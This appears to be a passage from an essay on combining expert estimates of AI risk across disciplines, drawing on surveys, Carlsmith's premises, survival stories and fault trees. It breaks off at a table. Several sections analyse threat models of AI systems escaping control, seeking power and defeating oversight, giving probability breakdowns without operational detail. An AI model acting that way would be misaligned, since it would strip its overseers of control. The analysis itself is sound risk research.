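One large survey came close to piecewise deference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

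Letting people rate only what they know seems to change the results. The survey also asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but only 20th in severity among the people who rated it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk may look more striking to people outside the area, though they also think the severity scale may have missed something that worried people.

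If governments and companies take no new measures, the five most severe risks have these average probabilities of catastrophe: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralization of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. The Fréchet bounds put the chance of at least one catastrophe between 21.5% and 89.9%. It would be 63% if the five were independent.

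Saeri and colleagues warn against working out a total like this, because they didn't ask for the joint probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated. If the catastrophes tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is below 63%. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, that would plausibly count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. In the extreme case, if the first two risks covered exactly the same events, the chance of either would be 21.5%, not the 38% given by the formula for independent events. Competitive dynamics, the danger that rivals will rush out unsafe systems, hardly looks like a separate catastrophe, because the resulting disaster would often belong under another heading.

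The problem gets worse with the whole list. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other six at least 5%. If all 24 were independent, the chance of some AI catastrophe within five years would be at least 89%. Nobody asked the experts about the overall chance, so none of them had to say whether they believed that figure.

None of these figures measures existential risk, because the survey's definition of "catastrophic" included much smaller disasters. It required more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage), or comparable damage to something like democracy.

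### Who answers which part

Which discipline answers each part can matter more than the uncertainty about how the parts are related. Suppose an AI system will escape only if training has given it a reason to try (A) and its developer's defences have a hole it can use (B), and that A and B are independent. A machine learning researcher puts A at 90% and B at 10%, while a security specialist puts A at 10% and B at 90%. The probability that both are true is 81% if the researcher answers A and the specialist answers B, but 1% if they swap.

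| Who answers A | Who answers B | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | Machine learning researcher | 9% |
| Security specialist | Security specialist | 9% |
| Machine learning researcher | Security specialist | 81% |
| Security specialist | Machine learning researcher | 1% |

Each expert puts the chance of escape at 9%. An outsider who asked only for their overall estimates would see that two people from different fields agreed exactly, and would probably feel reassured. But if she deferred to each expert on their own subject, she would get 81%, because both experts are worried about the part they understand and are relying on the other's part to prevent the escape.

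The 81% estimate can be right even though every expert says 9%. If each expert really is the authority on one part, each has used a bad estimate for the other part, and their agreement is a coincidence. The same reasoning can make an outsider less worried. If each expert thought their own part was unlikely to go wrong and the other's was likely to, piecewise deference would give 1%.

Piecewise deference can give an answer that none of the experts would accept. This is its main attraction, because it can correct a mistake they all make. It is also dangerous if the outsider has chosen the wrong owners for the parts, since the experts' own overall estimates would not reveal the error.

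A bias that all the fields share also grows when someone combines their answers. Saeri and colleagues think the people who rated a risk may have been especially worried about it because it was in their own area. Suppose the whole depends on five independent conditions, all necessary, and each has a 40% chance. The whole then has about a 1% chance. If the experts in every field are somewhat too worried and say 60%, the combined estimate is about 8%. Each expert is off by only 20 percentage points, but the combined estimate is almost eight times too high.

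The experts in the survey specialized in AI risk and had no track records as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's. But an outsider who gave every part to superforecasters would probably get much lower estimates.

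### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Judges face a version of the same problem. A court of three, for example, might have to find a defendant liable if, and only if, she had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did she break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority rejects liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that the court can avoid the inconsistency in two ways. It can vote on each premise and derive the verdict from the results (the premise-based procedure), or it can vote only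 on the verdict (the conclusion-based procedure). The defendant loses under the first and wins under the second. Legal scholars have never agreed on which is better.

A survey that asks AI researchers for the probability of extinction uses something like the conclusion-based procedure. Piecewise deference is closer to the premise-based one, except that a different group judges each premise.

Suppose three generalists are each right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The first two rows below compare the two ways of taking their vote.

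| Procedure | Both premises true, and the group says so | Only one true, but the group says both are |
|---|---|---|
| Three generalists vote on the conclusion | 49% | 11% |
| Three generalists vote on each premise | 61% | 17% |
| One specialist for each premise, right 90% of the time | 81% | 9% |
| One specialist for each premise, right 75% of the time | 56% | 19% |

Voting on the premises misses fewer real dangers than voting on the conclusion, but it raises more false alarms. If the two premises together meant catastrophe, Price's argument about chest pain would be a reason to vote on the premises, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

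List argues in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that how a group combines its members' judgments strongly affects whether it can meet the "rationality challenge" of making its judgments consistent and the "knowledge challenge" of making them true. Giving each premise to a specialist can help with both. The group can't contradict itself, because it accepts one answer on each premise and derives the conclusion from those answers. It is also more likely to be right if the specialists are good enough. In the table, a specialist who is right 90% of the time beats the generalists in both columns.

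But a group that defers to one specialist gives up the advantage of numbers. Three generalists who vote are right about a given premise 78% of the time, so the specialist has to do better than that to be worth deferring to. A specialist who is right 75% of the time knows more than any one of the generalists, but the group would do better to let the three vote. If the generalists all took their views from the same book, voting could lose its advantage, and the specialist would then be the better choice.

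A group also needs some procedure before it can have a judgment of its own. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts expert panels, courts and advisory committees, which have such a procedure, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which doesn't. The disciplines that bear on AI risk largely lack one at present.

### How separate panels can work together

In other subjects, statisticians have tried to build the procedure. European governments gave conflicting advice about the fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the confusion led them to commission a shared decision system called RODOS. Its separate modules estimated how much radioactive material would leave a plant, where the wind would take it and how it would affect people and crops. In *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) write that the system ended up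 passing only average values from one module to the next. They consider this naive because it discards each module's uncertainty.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose security specialists report that a system has, on average, a one in 1,000 chance of escaping on each attempt. Over 1,000 independent attempts, that implies a 63% chance of at least one escape. But the specialists may have meant that the chance was equally likely to be zero on every attempt or one in 500 on every attempt, in which case the correct figure would be 43%.

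Smith and colleagues were also helping Warwickshire County Council with a system for reducing food poverty. Crop experts, supply chain experts, doctors and sociologists each know about part of that problem. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes panels that defer to one another very much as piecewise deference recommends. Each panel adopts the other panels' models and conclusions on the subjects those panels cover.

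Before answers to the parts can be combined, everyone has to agree on which policies are under consideration, what kinds of outcome matter, and how the parts fit together. Smith and colleagues call agreement on the last point structural consensus. It covers which quantities describe the problem and which of them depend on which. The price of oil, for example, affects farming, transport and household budgets. If three panels each made their own forecast of it, the combined system could be inconsistent.

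The panels then have to provide enough information to score every policy, and one person has to be able to adopt all their beliefs without contradiction. Probabilities for the separate parts may not be enough. In an example from Smith and colleagues, one panel knows how food becomes contaminated and another knows about quality control. The public is in danger only if food is contaminated and the controls miss it. The panels test 100 items, but each looks only at the results for its own part. One puts the probability of contamination at 50%, and the other puts the probability that controls fail at 50%. Multiplying these gives 25%. But contamination and failed controls occurred together in only five of the items, so anyone who saw the full results would say about 5%. Both figures are consistent with the panels' two estimates, which allow anything from 0 to 50% (the Fréchet bounds).

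The panels' uncertainties must also be independent. Suppose each of two panels thinks the chance of its part is either 90% or 10%, has no idea which, and so reports 50%. The chance of both parts depends on how the two uncertainties are related, even though the reports are the same. It is 25% if they are unrelated, 41% (the average of 81% and 1%) if some unknown fact makes both chances high or both low, and 9% if that fact makes one high exactly when the other is low.

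Panels that start out independent may later be unable to revise their estimates separately. Suppose a company reveals only that its AI agents escaped in five of 100 tests. The chance that an agent tries to escape, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries, must be about 5%. If machine learning researchers then discover that the agents try half the time, security specialists will have to lower their estimate of success to about 10%, although they have learned nothing new about security. Smith and colleagues therefore want rules about what evidence to admit, and would exclude some evidence that might be informative.

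They would also leave out evidence that a panel finds convincing but couldn't defend in public, such as an unpublished study. A council that has to justify service cuts would probably want that much caution. For someone estimating AI risk, it could exclude a lot that matters, because much of the evidence about AI systems' goals is new or disputed.

In *Bayesian decision support for complex systems with many distributed experts*, Leonelli and Smith (2015) give conditions that are enough to make a system that combines forecasts from separate panels coherent. In an earlier working-paper version, they warn that without such a system, people risk making incoherent and indefensible decisions. Their conditions don't guarantee that the panels' numbers are accurate. They also assume that everyone shares the same broad picture of the problem and that only the detailed forecasts are left to separate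 panels.

With AI, researchers disagree about the broad picture. Field found that some see AI as a tool and others as an agent. The two groups would draw different diagrams of how the parts fit together, and the first group's might not include the system's own aims. Better numbers from each discipline wouldn't settle this disagreement, because they would go into different diagrams.

### When two fields own the same part

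Many sub-questions about AI are hybridised, so an outsider may have good reason to defer to two fields on the same part. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that this is harder than it sounds. He imagines two reliable weather forecasters, Al and Bert, who usually agree. Someone who respects both might want to follow three rules:

P(rain given that Al says a) = a

P(rain given that Bert says b) = b

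P(rain given that Al says a and Bert says b) = w × a + (1 − w) × b

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. In words, she adopts either forecast if it is the only one she hears, and takes a weighted average if she hears both. Each rule looks sensible. But unless she is certain that Al and Bert will agree, she can't follow all three without breaking the laws of probability.

A simplified version of the proof starts with her hearing Al say 60% and adopting that as her credence. She knows she will move part of the way towards Bert's forecast when she hears it. If she expected to move up on average, her credence should already be higher than 60%. So she must expect Bert, on average, to say 60% too. Likewise, whatever Bert says, she must expect Al to say the same on average.

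If the highest forecast either of them ever gives is, say, 90%, then on days when Al says 90%, Bert must average 90% without ever going above it, so he must say exactly 90% every time. The same is true of Al on days when Bert says 90%. On the remaining days, the same argument applies to the next highest forecast, and so on down the list, so the two forecasters never disagree.

One of the two solutions Gallow suggests is to stop adopting either forecaster's number when it is the only one available. In his example, Al and Bert each give a probability of either one-third or two-thirds. Someone who hears only that Al said one-third might settle on 42%, because Bert may have said two-thirds. Similarly, if both machine learning researchers and security specialists are experts on whether a system could escape, an outsider who has heard only from the researchers should allow for what the specialists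 might say and not simply adopt the researchers' number.

The other option is to rank the forecasters, so that Al's opinion always overrides Bert's. This is easier to apply, and it amounts to giving the part one owner after all.

Changing the weights doesn't help. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Wroński and Gyenis (2024) show that the same conflict arises with any method that always puts the combined credence between two differing forecasts. In their example, a parent wants to know whether a child ate a cookie with a peanut filling. One teacher, Dan, remembers only the cookie's colour and says either 40% or 60%. The other, Eve, remembers only its shape and says either 30% or 70%. When Eve says 30%, Dan's figure is always higher, so the combined credence is above 30% and the parent can't adopt Eve's number. Whether the parent can defer to Eve therefore depends on what Dan might say.

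She could follow both teachers if she let the combined credence go beyond either forecast. One rule that does this is

combined credence = a × b ÷ (a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b))

If Dan says 60% and Eve says 70%, the rule gives 78%. That makes sense when two people have separate evidence pointing the same way, as a machine learning researcher and a security specialist might. But with some other pairs of experts, she can't follow one of them if she uses the rule, though she could if she averaged.

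The conflict is also mild when experts seldom disagree. In another example from Wroński and Gyenis, two experts differ only 4% of the time, and someone who averages their forecasts can follow one of them exactly and stay within 0.2 percentage points of the other. When fields differ widely about an AI system, an outsider ends up much further from at least one of them.

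## How the choice of sub-questions changes the result

The argument for piecewise deference starts from the claim that the question of AI risk divides into sub-questions. Few people would deny this, but the question can be divided in many ways. Two people who agree about almost everything can reach very different estimates of the total risk because they started with different lists of sub-questions.

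### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known list is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. He considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control by 2070. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows the median answers a group of superforecasters gave in 2023.

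| Premise (by 2070) | Nearest field | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Machine learning | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Economics | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | Machine learning | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | None | 65% | 25% |
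| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | None | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Ethics | 95% | 40% |
| All six | None | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith got his 5% estimate by multiplying his probabilities for six premises. The estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and using deliberately low or high figures for the premises gave a range of about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The updated report still has the old figures for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind.

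If he had been certain of both the first two premises, the product would have risen only to 9.9%. Raising either the third or the fifth from 40% to 80% would have doubled it. Machine learning researchers could check a change in the third, but checking a change in the fifth would require someone who knows whether governments and companies could recover from a disaster already under way.

The table lists the nearest field for each premise, but none covers its premise completely. Machine learning researchers have no record of successful forecasts as far ahead as 2070. Economists study incentives, but Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was technical. He thought collections of specialised programs might do most jobs as well as a system that makes plans. The third premise compares safe systems with ones that look good enough to use, so it depends partly on what an executive is willing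 to overlook. Philosophers have methods for arguing about the sixth premise, but they never find out whether their conclusions were right.

The fourth and fifth sub-questions don't even have an obvious field to start with. Carlsmith doubted the fourth because smaller accidents would probably come first and teach people to be careful, the systems' abilities might be limited, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The fifth depends on how well a system could hide, steal computing power, make money and persuade people to work for it, and on how good everyone's defences were by then. A security specialist and a police fraud investigator could each answer part of that.

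Other writers divide much the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power. Carlsmith's third premise combines the two. An outsider using the newer list would probably take the claim about power to decision theorists, whom she might never think to ask if she were using Carlsmith's list.

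### Two ways to average the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve reviewers whose comments are public, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Their overall probabilities range from less than one in 100,000 to more than 75%. Nobody divided the premises among specialists, so the reviews aren't an example of piecewise deference.

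Someone who wanted a single figure from such a group could average the reviewers' totals, or average their answers to each premise and then multiply those averages. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six premises 90% and another gives each 10%. Their totals are 53% and one in a million, which average 27%. But the average answer to each premise is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%.

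Averaging the answers to each part can also give a higher result than averaging the totals. In the earlier example of an AI system's escape, a machine learning researcher and a security specialist each worried about their own part and trusted the other's, and both had a total of 9%. Averaging their answers gives 50% for each part, and multiplying these gives 25%.

Averaging the totals is sensible if each reviewer has a consistent view of the world and one of those views is roughly right, because averaging by premise would combine them into a view that neither reviewer holds. Averaging by premise is better if the reviewers mostly share a view and have made unrelated mistakes about its details. An outsider would need to know why the reviewers disagree before choosing a method, and she can't learn that from a table of numbers.

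Answers from the 21 superforecasters, recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment, show that the choice of sub-questions matters in practice. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their 1% estimate for the whole. (The product of the medians can differ from the median for the whole even if every forecaster is consistent.) They also answered a simpler pair of questions, giving AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of escaping control and causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two answers multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the total from the six premises. The later deadline explains some of the increase, but the same people were estimating much the same danger both times.

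The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave the last three 0.5%, about 50 times less than his 25%. Combining their estimate for the first half with his for the second gives 10%, while the reverse gives 0.1%. The two premises without even an obvious field are both in the second half, so an outsider has no discipline to ask which result is closer to the truth.

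### The multiple stage fallacy

Some people think lists like Carlsmith's are biased towards low answers, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. In a well-known example from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but 50% was almost certainly too low for the sixth stage, because a candidate who had already survived the first five would have looked very strong.

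*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes Yudkowsky's breakdown of the fallacy into three parts and applies it to a newer estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them with dangerous goals, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after some near misses, and 80% that the systems could then defeat humanity.

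Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't change their minds enough as they move down the list. Suppose someone thinks the two reviewers above, the one who says 90% throughout and the one who says 10%, are equally likely to be right. She gives the first premise 50%. If it turned out to be true, the 90% reviewer would look much more credible, so she should give the second premise 82%, the third 89%, and each of the others about 90%. The product is 27%. If she forgets to update and answers 50% every time, she gets 1.6%. Even when a column is headed "given the earlier premises", it is hard to imagine having been surprised three times and work out what one would then expect.

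People also forget that a disaster can happen without going through every stage. Bentham's Bulldog gets 2.6% from his whole chain, but gives a separate 8% to the chance that someone deliberately uses AI to do something terrible. A reader who took 2.6% as his estimate of the danger from AI would miss most of it. Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem in his own estimate, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled.

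Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives any stage more than 70% will get a combined probability of at most 34% for three stages, 12% for six and 3% for ten. They could make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

If the probabilities really are conditional, their product is still the probability that all the premises are true, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the list of premises. Carlsmith adds that an estimate with only one or two stages can hide how much has to happen. Someone who hears a vivid story about AI taking over might give it a 30% chance without noticing that it requires six separate things to go wrong. He also points out that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

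Bentham's Bulldog similarly responds that people often fail to multiply when they should, so errors are possible in both directions, and that he did assume at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. His critic replies that stating this assumption doesn't mean his estimates reflect it. Bentham's Bulldog had also recommended taking "the outside view on each step", judging each by how uncertain such things generally are. But a general impression of uncertainty can't easily account for four particular failures assumed to have already happened. The critic is right that this is a warning sign, though it doesn't show which of the five numbers is wrong or by how much.

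Carlsmith tried to test his estimate by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product, 4.6%, was very close to his original estimate. He got the same result when he stated the premises as reasons for hope. But he had made his numbers consistent across the versions, and he says he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would randomly assign people to different versions. When AI Impacts did that with questions about tasks and occupations, the two forecasts were decades apart.

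### Conjunctive and disjunctive lists

One of the reviewers, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, objects to the list's structure as well as its numbers. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the two kinds of model. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, since catastrophe requires all six conditions, while in Soares's disjunctive model any one of several conditions could be enough.

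If Soares is right, the good outcome, rather than catastrophe, depends on a long list of conditions. For example, it might require four things: researchers find a way to give AI systems safe goals, they find it in time, the leading companies use it, and nobody else builds a dangerous system without it. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of success is 41% and the chance of catastrophe is 59%.

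Either kind of list can be turned into the other. If a catastrophe needs six things, the absence of any one of them prevents it. So logic alone can't show which list is better. The disagreement is a factual one about whether people get several chances to stop the disaster and need only one to work, as in Carlsmith's picture, or have several ways to fail and must avoid them all, as in Soares's.

When the question is divided into years, the habit of avoiding extreme numbers raises the estimate of risk instead of lowering it. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the next century. These optimistic-sounding numbers imply a 63% chance of a catastrophe at some point in the century.

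### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity might come through. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying them.
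- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy them.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if something passes through a hole in every one. So

P(catastrophe) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

where each probability supposes that the earlier layers have failed.

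One purpose of asking how humanity might survive is to shift the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues think sceptics too easily dismiss stories about catastrophe as speculation, when survival needs a story too, and every story has its own difficulties. A ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, although each country could gain by breaking it. Oversight of arbitrarily powerful systems would have to be almost perfectly reliable. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh 2025) describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save it. This is useful for people who have only started from the opposite assumption, but it provides no new evidence. If their answers depend on which assumption they start from, they have reason to distrust both sets of answers.

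The list also changes which specialists an outsider would consult. Specialists in international relations have no obvious place in Carlsmith's table, although they might be able to help with the fourth and fifth premises. In the four-layer list, they would be the natural people to ask about a ban, which is one of the layers.

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of a list of conditions. If the lists are incomplete, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is too low and the estimate from survival stories is too high, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and humanity could survive by some fifth route even if all four stories failed. The philosopher Leonard Dung made the point about survival stories in a reply to the paper, and Cappelen and colleagues accept it.

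One list can't serve as the floor and the other as the ceiling, because they don't measure the same thing. Carlsmith counts only power-seeking by AI before 2070. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and include terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity. They also count humanity as surviving if AI takes political control but leaves people largely free in their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably call a catastrophe.

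The shape of a list matters most to someone who knows nothing. The table shows what happens if she answers every question with 50%.

| List | Catastrophe happens if | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | All six are true | 1.6% |
| Carlsmith's three premises | All three are true | 12.5% |
| Four survival stories | All four fail | 6.25% |
| Four requirements for a good outcome, as in the example above | Any one isn't met | 94% |

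Her answers contain no information about AI, yet the totals run from 1.6% to 94%. Experts with some evidence would do better. But a field with very little evidence about its part may well give an answer near 50%, and then whoever wrote the list of sub-questions influences the total more than the experts do.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. That depends on what counts as significant. If each of the four layers has a 68% chance of working when the others have failed, the risk is about 1%. To bring it down to one in 10,000, each would need a 90% chance. For an optimist, 68% doesn't seem unreasonable, but 90% is a lot to claim for four separate layers over thousands of years.

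### Splitting a layer and adding one

The total can also change a great deal within a single list. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts with the four survival stories at 50% each, which gives the 6.25% in the table. He then points out that people would probably use AI to oversee AI. If alignment has failed, they have no trustworthy AI to do it with. He therefore splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each half of the original 50%. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls to 25%. The total becomes

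0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is a rise of half, though Grossi describes it as roughly a third.

Grossi's general point is good, because someone who gave oversight a 50% chance may well have been counting on help from friendly AI. The exact figure is less well supported. Suppose there are 100 futures with extremely powerful AI, alignment fails in 50 of them, and oversight without aligned AI works in 25. If those 25 are spread evenly over all 100 futures, oversight works in a quarter of the 50 where alignment failed, as Grossi assumes. But Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as happening only when alignment has failed. In that case all 25 are among the 50, so oversight works in half of them and the total goes back to 6.25%.

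Grossi then observes that banning powerful AI would itself be a crude form of oversight. If there are three kinds of oversight instead of two, and only one is still available after a ban and alignment have both failed, the total reaches 10.4%.

The four stories may not be the only ones, so he then adds a fifth layer for every other way humanity might survive. Giving this layer a 50% chance halves the original total to 3.1%. If the layer contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the total would be 0.39%. His highest figure is about 27 times his lowest, although he used no new information about AI to get from one to the other.

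Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra layer a number or even a range. He thinks people often can't foresee what a technology will do, so they can't list every way of surviving it. For example, engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines. In his view, people can at most give a probability of catastrophe that depends on an assumption about the survival stories nobody has thought of.

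This may be too strict. In reply to Dung's version of the worry, Cappelen and colleagues compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason will nearly always be on it. Cappelen and colleagues think the survival stories also cover most of the plausible ways to survive, and they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much.

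They do accept one addition from Dung, a story in which many powerful AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones keep the others in check. They also suggest that a broad understanding of oversight could include something like it. For anyone who enters 50% for every story, counting it as a fifth story cuts the total from 6.25% to 3.1%, while counting it as part of oversight leaves the total unchanged.

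A person with real evidence about oversight shouldn't change her mind just because somebody has split the question in two. She can notice that her answers to the parts have to add up to her answer to the whole, and adjust them. Psychologists have tested whether people do this.

### What people leave off a list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of a tree for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine trouble, vandalism and all other problems. People estimated what share of failures each branch caused, and on average they gave "all other problems" 7.8%.

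A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but the second group gave it 14%. Professional mechanics made much the same mistake. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a problem more important when the tree presented it as two branches instead of one.

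The experiment weakens the comparison with a party, because drivers know roughly as much about cars that won't start as hosts know about friends who don't turn up. It also suggests that a small allowance for whatever a list has missed is likely to be too small. Carlsmith lists dangers, so the risk is higher than he thought if the one or two percentage points he allows for others are too few. Cappelen and colleagues instead list ways to survive, and allowing too little for unlisted ones would make their estimate of the risk too high.

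People who spend months on a list may leave out less than someone who looks at a diagram for a few minutes. Nuclear engineers are a better comparison, because they spent years on theirs.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, serious reactor accidents were too rare to estimate their frequency by counting, but pumps and valves failed fairly often. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used fault trees to work out how those small failures could combine into a large one. Their Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975, estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about one in 20,000 per year.

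The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed fault trees as a method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't determine whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low.

A single cause can disable several safeguards, just as one stolen password can open several barriers around an AI system. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation. The fire damaged cables that served many of the plant's safety systems.

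In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood their instruments then cut back the emergency supply. American commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. If the study's figure were right, the chance of a core melting in that time would have been only about 2.5%. The accident was evidence that the figure was too low, though a single accident can't show by how much.

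The study had nonetheless identified this kind of accident as important. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, while Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. The team was less successful at accounting for operators who misread a situation and made it worse. An analyst can use the manual to list every step an operator might forget, but has no similar source for the wrong actions an operator might choose.

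Rasmussen's reactor study was a better guide to which parts of a reactor needed attention than to the total risk. Lists of sub-questions about AI may be useful in the same way. Comparing Carlsmith's estimates with the superforecasters' shows that they disagree mostly about whether people could contain a disaster once it had begun, which is worth knowing even if neither 5% nor 1% is reliable. But Rasmussen's team had the plans of real reactors, which showed what each pump cooled, and critics could check the team's trees against the same plans. Nobody has such a plan for how AI will develop, so an outsider has to choose a list before she knows which specialists she needs.

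## What lies between the fields

An outsider may have chosen her sub-questions, found a good specialist for each and received careful answers, and still lack something she needs. A gap is anything the overall answer requires that no field supplies. Three kinds matter for AI risk:

- Shifted term: two fields use the same word for different quantities.
- Borrowed assumption: one field takes something for granted about another field's subject, usually that it will stay much as it is today.
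- Feedback loop: an answer in one field changes the answer in another, which then changes the answer in the first.

A council planning a new road could run into all of these problems. The traffic engineer measures the road's capacity in cars per hour, while the bus company measures it in people per hour. The engineer forecasts traffic assuming the town will stay the same size, and a housebuilder forecasts sales assuming the roads will stay clear. Even if everyone explains their terms and assumptions, neither the engineer nor the builder can say how full the road will end up, because it will attract new houses whose residents will drive on it.

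The outsider can find a term that the two specialists use differently by asking each of them how they would measure it. She may still miss an assumption that one field has borrowed from the other, so she also has to ask what each specialist holds fixed in their forecast. Both questions can leave a feedback loop unresolved, because someone still has to work out how strong the effect is around the whole loop.

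### Writing code and shipping software

Machine learning researchers often measure how well AI performs a task, while economists want to know how much more people get of what they want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the gap between the two in software.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help determine when each developer had started using AI tools. Many people who seemed not to be using AI were probably using it privately, so they compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

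The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (bundles of related code changes) by 40%. Adding the second generation brought the increase to 140%, and the third brought it to 180%. The amount of finished software increased much less.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
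|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

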